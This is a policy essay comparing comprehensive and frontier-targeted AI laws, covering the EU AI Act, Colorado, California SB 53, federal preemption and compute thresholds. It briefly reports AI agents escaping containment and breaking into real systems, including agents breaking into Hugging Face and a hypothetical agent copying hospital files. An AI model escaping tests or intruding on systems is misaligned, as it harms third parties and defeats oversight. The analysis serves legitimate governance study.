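California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American frontier AI law. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. All three require large developers to report certain incidents to the state and to publish a frontier AI framework, which is a written account of how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit starting in 2028. The table compares these laws with the broad ones.

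| | EU AI Act | Texas HB 1709 as filed and Colorado's 2024 Act | California, New York and Illinois frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Companies that make, import, distribute or use AI | Developers and business users of high-risk AI; in Texas, distributors too | Large frontier developers |
| Which harms count | Damage to health, safety and fundamental rights, plus large-scale harm from the biggest models | Mainly discrimination in important decisions | Catastrophic risk |
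| How much conduct the law prescribes | A lot for high-risk uses, less for models | A moderate amount: reasonable care and impact assessments | Little: the developer publishes its own procedures and follows them |
| Approval before release | A conformity assessment for high-risk systems, usually by the provider itself; none for models | None | None |
| Who writes the standard | Standards bodies for high-risk uses; independent experts for the models' code of practice | Legislators, with some detail left to officials | The developer, on topics the legislature chooses |

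The second row matters most for internal control. CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state frontier law. The Texas and Colorado laws covered a broad range of organizations, including banks, landlords, hospitals and schools, but nearly always to prevent one harm, discrimination. A developer could have fully complied with Colorado's 2024 Act even if its test agents broke into Hugging Face, so copying the Act would have done very little to address a lawmaker's concerns about the events of 2026.

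A targeted law can also be demanding. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only the most powerful models, but it would have required developers to be able to shut them down completely and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. According to CSIS, the most demanding state proposals failed, and those that became law mostly resemble what the industry was already doing. This outcome reflects politics more than the design of targeted laws, since a legislature could write a one-page statute that forbids five companies from releasing a model without a licence.

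No law in the table requires such a licence, though OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. In spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House considered some form of government review before release, but the order it issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access. For now, neither comprehensive nor targeted laws require approval before a frontier model is released, so they don't differ on this point.

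The approaches differ more sharply in the last row, which covers who writes the standard. A company that writes its own can adapt quickly and draw on what its engineers know, but it can also write a standard so vague that it will never break it. Outside standard-setters reduce that risk but take longer, as the EU found with its rules for high-risk AI systems.

### The case for a broad law

The obvious argument for a comprehensive law is that AI can cause the same harm whoever built it. A job applicant rejected because of a faulty score is just as badly off if the software came from a ten-person start-up, which a law confined to frontier developers would not cover. Separate laws for hiring, lending and housing could cover the start-up, but legislators would have to notice each new use and pass a rule for it, and companies can adopt AI for new purposes faster than legislatures can act.

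Another argument for a comprehensive law is that it can give duties to both the developer of a model and the employer that uses it. The developer knows a lot about its model but almost nothing about the people the employer scores with it, while the employer knows more about those people but little about the model. A comprehensive law can require the developer to pass on what the employer needs to know. For example, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a developer that sells a tool for important decisions to tell its customers about the tool's known limitations and notify them of updates likely to change how it performs. A rule that covered only employers couldn't impose this duty on developers, and there would be no reason to include it in a law about frontier models.

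Everyday harms also had better evidence than catastrophic ones, at least until recently. Bommasani and colleagues relied on an international scientific report that listed bias, scams, privacy violations and fake intimate images among the harms with established evidence. The report described the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing. A law limited to catastrophic risk therefore leaves out the harms that were best documented in 2025. Models have since broken into real systems, which defenders of frontier laws can cite in response, but no public case in 2026 came close to the casualties or damage that the statutes call catastrophic.

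Bommasani and colleagues also note that a knife on a playground is a different matter from a knife elsewhere, which supports regulating uses. Their report focused on frontier models because of the governor's request. It expressly left out subjects such as employment and the environmental effects of data centres, and it took no position on any bill. The report is not an argument against broad laws, though opponents of such laws sometimes treat it as one.

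### The case for targeting, and "trust but verify"

Supporters of targeted rules argue first that few specialists can judge whether a developer can contain its agents, and many of them work for the developers. A state that hired ten could examine five companies in some depth, but those ten would accomplish very little if they had to cover every employer, bank and landlord that uses AI. Colorado gives an idea of what legislators are willing to spend on enforcement. For the first year of SB 26-189, they gave the state's law department an extra $46,190, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department already has consumer-protection lawyers, and a notice rule is easier to enforce than a containment rule, but this is very little money for a law that covers seven areas of life.

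A further reason to assign specialists to frontier developers first is that their systems could cause more harm than any developer could pay for. When a hiring tool is biased, courts and employers can at least correct it and compensate some of the applicants it rejected.

The other argument is about when to commit to detailed rules. The international report that Bommasani and colleagues drew on described an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers who act before they understand the risk may write useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Bommasani and colleagues proposed starting with laws that produce evidence, such as those on public disclosure, access for outside researchers and the reporting of harmful events. Lawmakers would then write stricter standards if the evidence justified them.

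Bommasani and colleagues argue, partly from history, that a government should use a company's expertise but have somebody independent check its claims, an approach they call "trust but verify". Tobacco companies suppressed independent research for years, and oil companies had internal documents about climate risk that outsiders would have wanted to see. Bommasani and colleagues don't accuse AI developers of the same motives.

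In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, by a Carnegie Endowment group including Ziosi (2026), applied the idea to SB 53. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management, because they have most of the technical knowledge, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims. The group considers the law a first step and thinks California still needs better ways to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

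This argument is persuasive up to a point, but California has so far legislated much less verification than the slogan suggests. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to California's SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and New York's law lost a similar requirement before it was signed. Developers in both states have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators but don't have to use them. Of the three states, only Illinois has made independent checks compulsory.

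A legislature that starts with a disclosure law also risks never going further. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early policy choices are hard to undo, citing the design of the internet as an example. They use this to argue for building safety in early, but it applies to disclosure laws too. Once companies have built compliance departments around a published framework, they will have good reason to resist stricter rules. A legislature can reduce this risk by setting a review date and stating in advance what evidence would lead it to tighten the law. For instance, it could commit to reconsidering compulsory audits if two developers failed to report serious incidents on time.

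Two of the argument's supporters have since joined frontier AI developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, is at OpenAI. The Carnegie report discloses these moves, and another of its writers now works for the California emergency office that receives incident reports under SB 53. These ties don't make the reasoning wrong, but a law that lets companies design their own controls suits those companies, so it is worth asking whether the evidence it produces is enough to judge them by.

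### A worked example: screening job applicants

Suppose a large frontier developer lets its product team change a model without anyone else's approval and gives nobody on its night shift the authority to stop a test. A supermarket chain with shops in Munich, Denver and Los Angeles uses the model to score job applicants. After an update that nobody tested on hiring, the model starts to mark down applicants with gaps in their work history, and the chain rejects an unusual number of mothers. That same week, an agent running on the model escapes from a security test and copies files from a hospital. Both problems arise because the developer has made nobody responsible for stopping risky updates and tests.

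In Munich, assuming the EU's high-risk duties have started, the chain's obligations depend on how it got the tool. If it bought a screening product that a software firm had built on the model, the firm is the provider and has to manage the risk of bias and check the product before selling it. The chain has to oversee the product's use and inform applicants. If the chain's own staff wrote instructions for a general chatbot, the chain probably becomes the provider because it gave the tool a high-risk purpose, and its personnel department could easily take on a provider's duties without realising it.

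The frontier developer has duties too. It must tell the software firm about the model's abilities and limits and, if the model poses systemic risk, secure it and address the dangers that the hospital theft revealed. As written, the EU Act covers both harms, but it has a gap for research and testing before a model goes on the market. If the agent had been running on an unreleased successor, the developer could argue that the Act didn't yet apply.

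In the Denver case, the developer and the chain would both have owed applicants reasonable care under the 2024 Act. The chain would also have had to reassess the system after a modification, but it would have had 90 days to do so and could have rejected many mothers in that time.

From January 2027, most of the duties fall on the chain. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool. After a rejection, it has 30 days to explain the tool's part in the decision, and it must offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. It probably can't avoid these duties by showing that a manager made the final choice. *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that, under the October draft of the rules, officials would presume a score influenced a decision if the manager saw the score and the decision matched it. The impact assessment that Colorado dropped was better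 suited to finding the bias than human review is, because the bias shows up only across hundreds of applicants and a reviewer looks at one at a time.

The frontier developer's duties depend on how it sold the model. If it marketed the model for hiring, it has to give notice of the update within a reasonable time, which might have alerted the chain. But the Colorado General Assembly made exceptions for general-purpose products. A developer doesn't have to document uses for which it never marketed, configured or licensed its tool, and a company doesn't count as a developer if its component ends up in a screening product without its actual knowledge. The company that caused the problem could therefore have no duties, while the chain has to explain a score without being able to see how it was produced. Neither Colorado law addresses the hospital case.

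**Los Angeles.** SB 53 reverses the result. The developer must publish a framework describing how it governs and limits catastrophic risk, and it can face penalties for not following it. If the framework promised that a named team could stop any test, the empty night shift would break that promise even before an agent got out. Whether the developer has to report the hospital theft depends on how the statute defines a critical safety incident, and a theft of files with no injuries might well not qualify. The New York and Illinois laws work similarly, but in Illinois an auditor might find the empty night shift during an annual visit.

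The frontier laws impose no duties on the supermarket and don't help the rejected mothers, who would have to use other laws. Federal civil-rights law already forbids employment discrimination, whatever tool the employer uses. California's privacy regulator has also written rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day as Colorado's (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act, and only where the tool replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, so they wouldn't cover the chain if a manager really weighed each application.

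California has one law for frontier developers and separate rules for employers, which is probably the most practical arrangement for an American state. Each part can go to officials who understand it, and if a court strikes down one, the other stays in force. The weak point is that SB 53 requires a developer to publish how it guards against catastrophe, but does not require it to warn a supermarket that an update has changed how the model reads a CV. A state that chooses two laws can close this gap without regulating every use of AI by requiring developers to notify business customers of significant changes to a model, as Colorado did for tools sold for important decisions.

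## Weighing the critics' case against comprehensive regulation

Critics of broad AI laws raise seven main objections, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality. Some of it comes from careful studies of an earlier European law, and some from a trade group's own assumptions. Several of the objections also apply to a narrow law for frontier developers, so lawmakers can't avoid them just by choosing the narrower option.

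### Compliance costs

Businesses pay for lawyers, documentation, tests and staff time to comply with a regulation, and a broad law imposes these costs on far more businesses than a targeted one. In 2021, when the EU AI Act was still a draft, researchers produced two very different estimates of what compliance would cost.

The European Commission, relying on work by Andrea Renda and colleagues at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of most technology regulation, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. He calculated that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system and lose 40 percent of its profit.

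Mueller also used the CEPS figures. Most of his €400,000 is the cost of building a quality management system (written procedures for design, testing and correcting faults) from scratch. The CEPS researchers replied that many firms already have such a system, and that he had applied costs meant for high-risk systems far too widely. Their reply weakens the €31 billion estimate more than the €400,000 one, because a ten-person company selling its first hiring tool probably doesn't have a quality system, even though a maker of medical devices has had one for years. Nobody can check either forecast yet, because the high-risk duties haven't started.

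American businesses make similar complaints about rules on using AI. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that the California privacy regulator's rule on automated decisions would cost more than half a billion dollars. The rule applies to companies in finance, health care, employment and education.

Compliance costs look much smaller relative to a company's spending when a law covers only frontier developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, most of the heavier duties would apply to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If complying cost such a company $10 million over those years, the law would add at most 1 percent to its development spending.

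### Europe's data protection law as a precedent

The best measurements of how a broad technology law affects business come from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the handling of personal data in the EU since May 2018. Critics of the AI Act often cite two of these studies.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the lost apps had few users, but nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, so the researchers expected that some of the missing apps would have succeeded. Using an economic model, they estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the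 long run. The Play Store operates worldwide, so the researchers had no unaffected store for comparison, and other changes in 2018 could explain part of the drop.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. They reported in a 2018 working paper that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. Young companies were affected most. The data ended in September 2018, four months after the law took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see how officials would enforce it.

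These results carry over to AI only in part. The GDPR covers nearly every business that handles personal data, and it restricted the sale of that data, which was the main source of income for many free apps. The AI Act mostly requires documents, tests and oversight, and leaves most AI software unregulated. European lawmakers may also have been glad to lose some of the apps that disappeared, and neither study measured the value of better privacy.

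A small company building a high-risk tool most resembles the app developers that faced the GDPR in 2018. It has little money, an uncertain product and new legal duties, and some such companies will probably give up or never start. A company that spends billions of dollars training a model won't leave the business because it has to publish a safety framework. The GDPR studies are therefore decent evidence against putting heavy duties on start-ups, but weak evidence against frontier laws.

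### Slower adoption by ordinary firms

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries pull ahead more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it first. His examples include the late nineteenth century, when the United States spread new manufacturing machinery across many industries while Germany led in chemicals, and the late twentieth, when Japan made excellent electronics but American businesses made wider use of computers.

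On this view, a rule that discourages thousands of hospitals and supermarkets from using AI could do more damage than one that costs OpenAI some money. A forecast for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), fits this reasoning. Arnon estimated that AI was adding only 0.01 percentage points to annual productivity growth in 2025 because most businesses had yet to deploy it. He expects the contribution to peak at about 0.2 points in the early 2030s as more of them do.

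Rules on the uses of AI put the paperwork on the customers who must adopt AI for it to spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such rules can also burden developers, because customers who face compliance costs buy less. The GDPR again provides some evidence. Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. After the law took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than the comparison group.

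But Ding himself explains the spread of technologies mainly by skills. Countries did well when they trained many ordinary engineers and connected them with businesses, so his history supports technical colleges more than deregulation. Storing less personal data was also one of the GDPR's aims. A cautious bank may be more willing to buy an AI system if the law makes the seller explain the system's limits, although there is little evidence on how often this happens.

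If Ding is right, lawmakers have a reason to put duties on developers rather than on their customers. Developers can still pass the burden on to customers by raising prices or withholding products. In 2024 Meta withheld a new version of its Llama model from Europe and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. A requirement to publish a safety framework is unlikely to provoke that response, but an open-ended duty to prevent any misuse might.

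### An advantage for big companies

A legal department costs much the same whether a product has a thousand users or a billion, so regulation can protect large companies from smaller rivals. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found this effect when they studied more than 27,000 websites around the start of the GDPR. In the first week, the websites cut their use of outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, by 15 percent for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, the part of the market that regulators watched most closely.

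A law can avoid much of the problem by exempting small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defends it by saying that tying coverage to large research spending lets smaller innovators get on with building (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Such a rule gives smaller challengers a cost advantage, at least until they reach the threshold. The objection is stronger against the EU AI Act, which makes some allowances for small firms but still applies its high-risk duties to them.

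### Rules that age, and the 2026 Omnibus

AI changes faster than legislatures can amend statutes. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that in September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released models that gained much of their ability by spending more time on each answer. The smallest, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

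SB 1047 was a narrow bill, so narrow rules can become outdated too. Letting officials update thresholds helps, but the FRONTIER Act, as summarised, would only let them raise its thresholds. They could exempt companies as computing gets cheaper but couldn't extend the law to a small model that turned out to be dangerous. Duties become outdated much more slowly than thresholds. For example, a rule that someone on every shift must have the authority to stop a test would have made sense in 2020 and probably still will in 2035.

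The EU AI Act's duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards weren't ready. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to AI, data and cybersecurity rules. It expected the whole package to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

The AI part of the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It delayed the duties for the listed uses by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. It also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

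Critics can fairly call this a failure of comprehensive regulation, since lawmakers had promised detailed rules for many industries and couldn't supply the details in time. Companies that prepared early spent money to meet a deadline that was postponed at the last moment. The delay also deprived job applicants and borrowers of 16 months of protection, though industry tends to leave them out of its complaints.

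Better drafting would have prevented part of this. The Commission originally proposed to start the duties a set time after the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. If the 2024 Act had worked that way, businesses would not have faced a deadline without standards. The final amendment fixes those two dates, which makes planning easier, but the duties will start even if the standards are not ready.

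### Regulators without expertise

A regulator that doesn't understand a model may demand useless paperwork or accept a bad safety case because it sounds technical. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that government is short of technical experts, and they worry that a law whose scope widens would divert those experts from the most dangerous systems.

The US government does have some specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that a draft bill released in June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029. That is about $274,000 a day, roughly half what OpenAI was spending a day to search its old records for rogue agents.

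Limiting a law to a few developers eases the shortage of qualified officials, but those officials have to make harder judgments. Someone who can judge whether a test environment really keeps an AI agent contained could probably earn several times as much at the company being inspected. Outside auditors can supply some of that knowledge, but the government still has to be able to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

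### Losing ground to China

Representative Erin Houchin, another Republican sponsor, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws, according to MeriTalk. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), sent to Congress by organisations that favour limited government, also calls conflicting state rules a threat to national security. The reasoning is that American developers would lose time and money complying with rules that their Chinese competitors don't face.

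The concern about losing ground to China matters only if a rule slows development enough to change who is ahead. Lawyers and safety staff can meet a requirement to publish a framework or report an incident while training continues. No public study shows that California's frontier law has delayed a model. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a state senator argues that compliance costs are trivial for trillion-dollar companies, and that China is catching up despite having far more national AI regulation than the United States. Since 2023, Chinese companies offering chatbots to the public have had to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments if the service can influence public opinion.

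The comparison with China proves less than the senator suggests, because Chinese developers might have advanced faster without those rules. But it does show that regulation and rapid progress can coexist.

The objection is stronger when a government can halt work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for 90 days at a time after a full finding. Several months could matter in a close race, and a lawmaker who grants that power should acknowledge this. Requiring developers to protect their models, by contrast, helps preserve whatever lead they have, because the quickest way for a Chinese company to catch up would be to steal a finished American model.

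### Conflicting state laws

Companies that operate nationally say that state legislatures will produce fifty sets of rules. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Crenshaw reports that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws, although a survey of worries doesn't measure what the laws cost.

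Laws that differ don't necessarily conflict. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but a developer that always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, gave a better example of conflict at a conference on 1 December, saying that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

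Differing definitions can cause problems even when states impose similar duties. As Ball and Ramakrishnan note, two states could use the same computing threshold but count failed training runs differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not the other. That would be a nuisance for a company like Google but a much bigger problem for a small business selling software in thirty states.

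#### The $600 billion estimate

Congress can end such differences through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The total has two parts, both simple enough to check.

The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper procurement. Wagener expects the government to spend about $1.3 trillion over ten years on professional services such as consulting and accounting. He cites CCIA research showing that workers who use AI tools are 15 percent more productive, then assumes, without citing evidence, that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a productivity gain of 3 percent, and he assumes contractors would pass all of it on to the government in lower prices.

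The remaining $561 billion is the sum of each year's extra tax revenue. Wagener takes Arnon's estimate that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $659 billion in that year, and assumes that the Treasury will collect 17.3 percent of the increase.

But Arnon compared an economy with AI to one without it. His 1.5 percent is the total effect of AI, including gains that would occur even if Congress preempted no state laws. Wagener credits all of it to preemption, which in effect assumes that state laws would otherwise eliminate every productivity gain from AI for a decade. Arnon's very preliminary estimate is that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA's figure for preemption alone is therefore 50 percent higher than Arnon's estimate for all of AI.

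Wagener's own assumptions imply a smaller number. If preemption raises adoption by 20 percent and the gains rise in proportion, preemption accounts for one sixth of the total, or about $94 billion in tax revenue. That estimate still depends on the unsupported 20 percent figure. He also calls Arnon's forecast the most conservative of the leading ones. But according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, the Congressional Budget Office has since projected that AI will raise annual productivity growth by only 0.1 percentage points over the next decade, which adds up to about 1 percent.

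Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the savings at up to $269 billion. That total included more from procurement ($65 billion) and much less from taxes ($204 billion) than the later estimate, because Wagener used different forecasts. Neither estimate subtracts the harm that state laws prevent. National rules could well save money, but the $600 billion figure is not usable evidence of how much.

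#### Floors and ceilings

Congress can preempt state law with a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor because employers must pay at least that much, but states can require more. Federal law on airline fares is a ceiling because states can't regulate fares at all. If Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident, a floor would replace California's 15 days and leave New York's 72 hours in place. A ceiling would set the deadline at seven days everywhere, so New Yorkers would get slower reports than they do now.

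Congress can also block state laws without writing any rules of its own. In 2025 Republicans tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* objected that the moratorium would replace state laws "with nothing", and that its wording was loose enough to stop lawsuits over deaths and fraud. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

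President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, attorneys general from 22 other states and the District of Columbia also objected, and by June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts.

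#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released the draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models, but not those on how people use them. It therefore threatened California's training-data law and the three state frontier laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption did enough damage to make it worse than no bill.

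Some conservatives also objected. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours preemption, regarded the limits on scope and duration as a compromise.

Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. Its narrower preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Despite the word "new", Trahan's July summary says the clause is aimed at the existing frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The clause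 would probably not preempt California's training-data law, which isn't about catastrophic risk.

As introduced, the clause was a ceiling on those subjects. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that made it a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and much depends on its wording. For example, Illinois might require stricter audits than Congress but allow more time for incident reports. A court would then need to know whether to compare the laws as a whole or duty by duty. Comparing them duty by duty would be clearer and keep the stronger protection each time, but companies would have to follow a mix of state and federal rules.

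#### The states' reply and the position in Congress

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the December conference that states had acted because Congress hadn't. He agreed that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wanted states to keep control over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He also attacked a three-year preemption provision, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." (The June draft had such a limit, while Trahan's July summary lists no end date.)

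The New York senator argues that critics of the state patchwork compare it with a good national law, but Congress hasn't passed one, so for now the alternative to state rules is almost no rules. Experience in 2026 supports this. If a federal law had preempted state rules that year without replacing them, it would have removed the only American laws written for frontier developers just as their agents were breaking into other people's systems.

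Congress can reduce the differences among state rules without weakening protections. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested at the same conference that it identify the strongest state protections and match them nationally. States would then have little reason to go further, and courts could resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law under ordinary preemption rules. States can also reduce duplication, as California's SB 53 does by letting the state accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal standard is at least as strict.

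None of this is close to becoming law. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December he had not signed on to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January has to start again.

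Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, so the next Congress is more likely to set a floor for state rules than a ceiling. But they are four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever they pass. Fiefia and Butler both doubted that a law would pass within a year, while Schruers expected some federal action but not necessarily a comprehensive bill. The same elections gave Democrats full control of six more states, so companies could face more state laws before a national one.

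### Which objections apply to targeted rules

The objections with the best data behind them are based on the GDPR and mostly concern harm to small firms and ordinary users of technology. A law confined to frontier developers avoids most of that harm, but not every problem.

| Objection | Does it also apply to targeted rules? | What better drafting can do |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs | Only slightly, since the companies covered are very rich | Exempt small firms and accept quality systems they already have |
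| Slower adoption | Hardly, unless developers raise prices or withhold products | Put duties on the developer where it has the information |
| Advantage to big companies | No, if small rivals are exempt | Set a size threshold |
| Rules that age | Yes, especially technical thresholds | Let officials move thresholds both ways and set review dates |
| Regulators without expertise | Yes, and the technical questions are harder | Very little, because this takes money and staff |
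| Losing ground to China | Yes for powers to halt work, barely for disclosure | Limit how long a halt can last |
| Conflicting state laws | Yes, wherever states regulate the same developers | Share definitions, accept equivalent reports and set a strong federal floor |

Lack of expertise is the hardest of these to fix. A legislature can correct a bad threshold quickly, but hiring people who can tell whether a developer's containment works may take years. The legislature should fund those salaries in the same bill that imposes the duties, because a developer will soon notice if nobody at the regulator can understand its reports.

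## Deciding which companies are covered

A law for frontier developers needs a trigger, a test that determines whether the law applies to a particular company or model. A model trigger depends on the AI model, usually on how much computing went into training it. A use trigger depends on what people use the model for, such as screening job applicants. A company trigger depends on the developer, for example on its revenue or research spending.

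### SB 1047 and the compute threshold

Rules that cover developers based on their models usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Developers can estimate it from the model's design, since training takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token (a fragment of text the model learns from). A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, needs about 10^26 FLOP. Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of capacity, reach 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines on general-purpose models.

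California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost at least $100 million to train. It would also have covered versions that somebody had spent $10 million or more modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI*. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If they failed and such harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued them.

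Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that the 10^26 FLOP threshold was a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had shown that models become dangerous at that amount of compute. Legislators added the $100 million test because computing keeps getting cheaper, and fairly ordinary companies would eventually be able to afford 10^26 FLOP.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Newsom (2024) warned in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which is in effect an argument for a use trigger.

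A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. That is more consistent with his veto of SB 1047 than it looks, because that bill would have exposed developers to lawsuits over how carefully they worked, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish documents and report incidents. A crude threshold does less harm when the duties are light, so a legislature planning heavier duties needs a better one.

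### The argument for company triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan use SB 1047 as their main example of a model trigger. They accept that the law often relies on proxies, but argue that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for what a model can do. The initial stage of training once took about 99 percent of training compute. By mid-2025, observers put the later stages, in which developers reward a model for good answers, at 10 to 20 percent. Training compute also leaves out the extra time on each answer that made OpenAI's o1 models so capable. A company can also run hundreds of small models together on one task. Each might be far below the threshold, but nobody has shown that the group is safer than one large model.

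Developers can also get around a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less training. Curl (*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, 2025) points out that a developer could keep the teacher private and release a student outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model.

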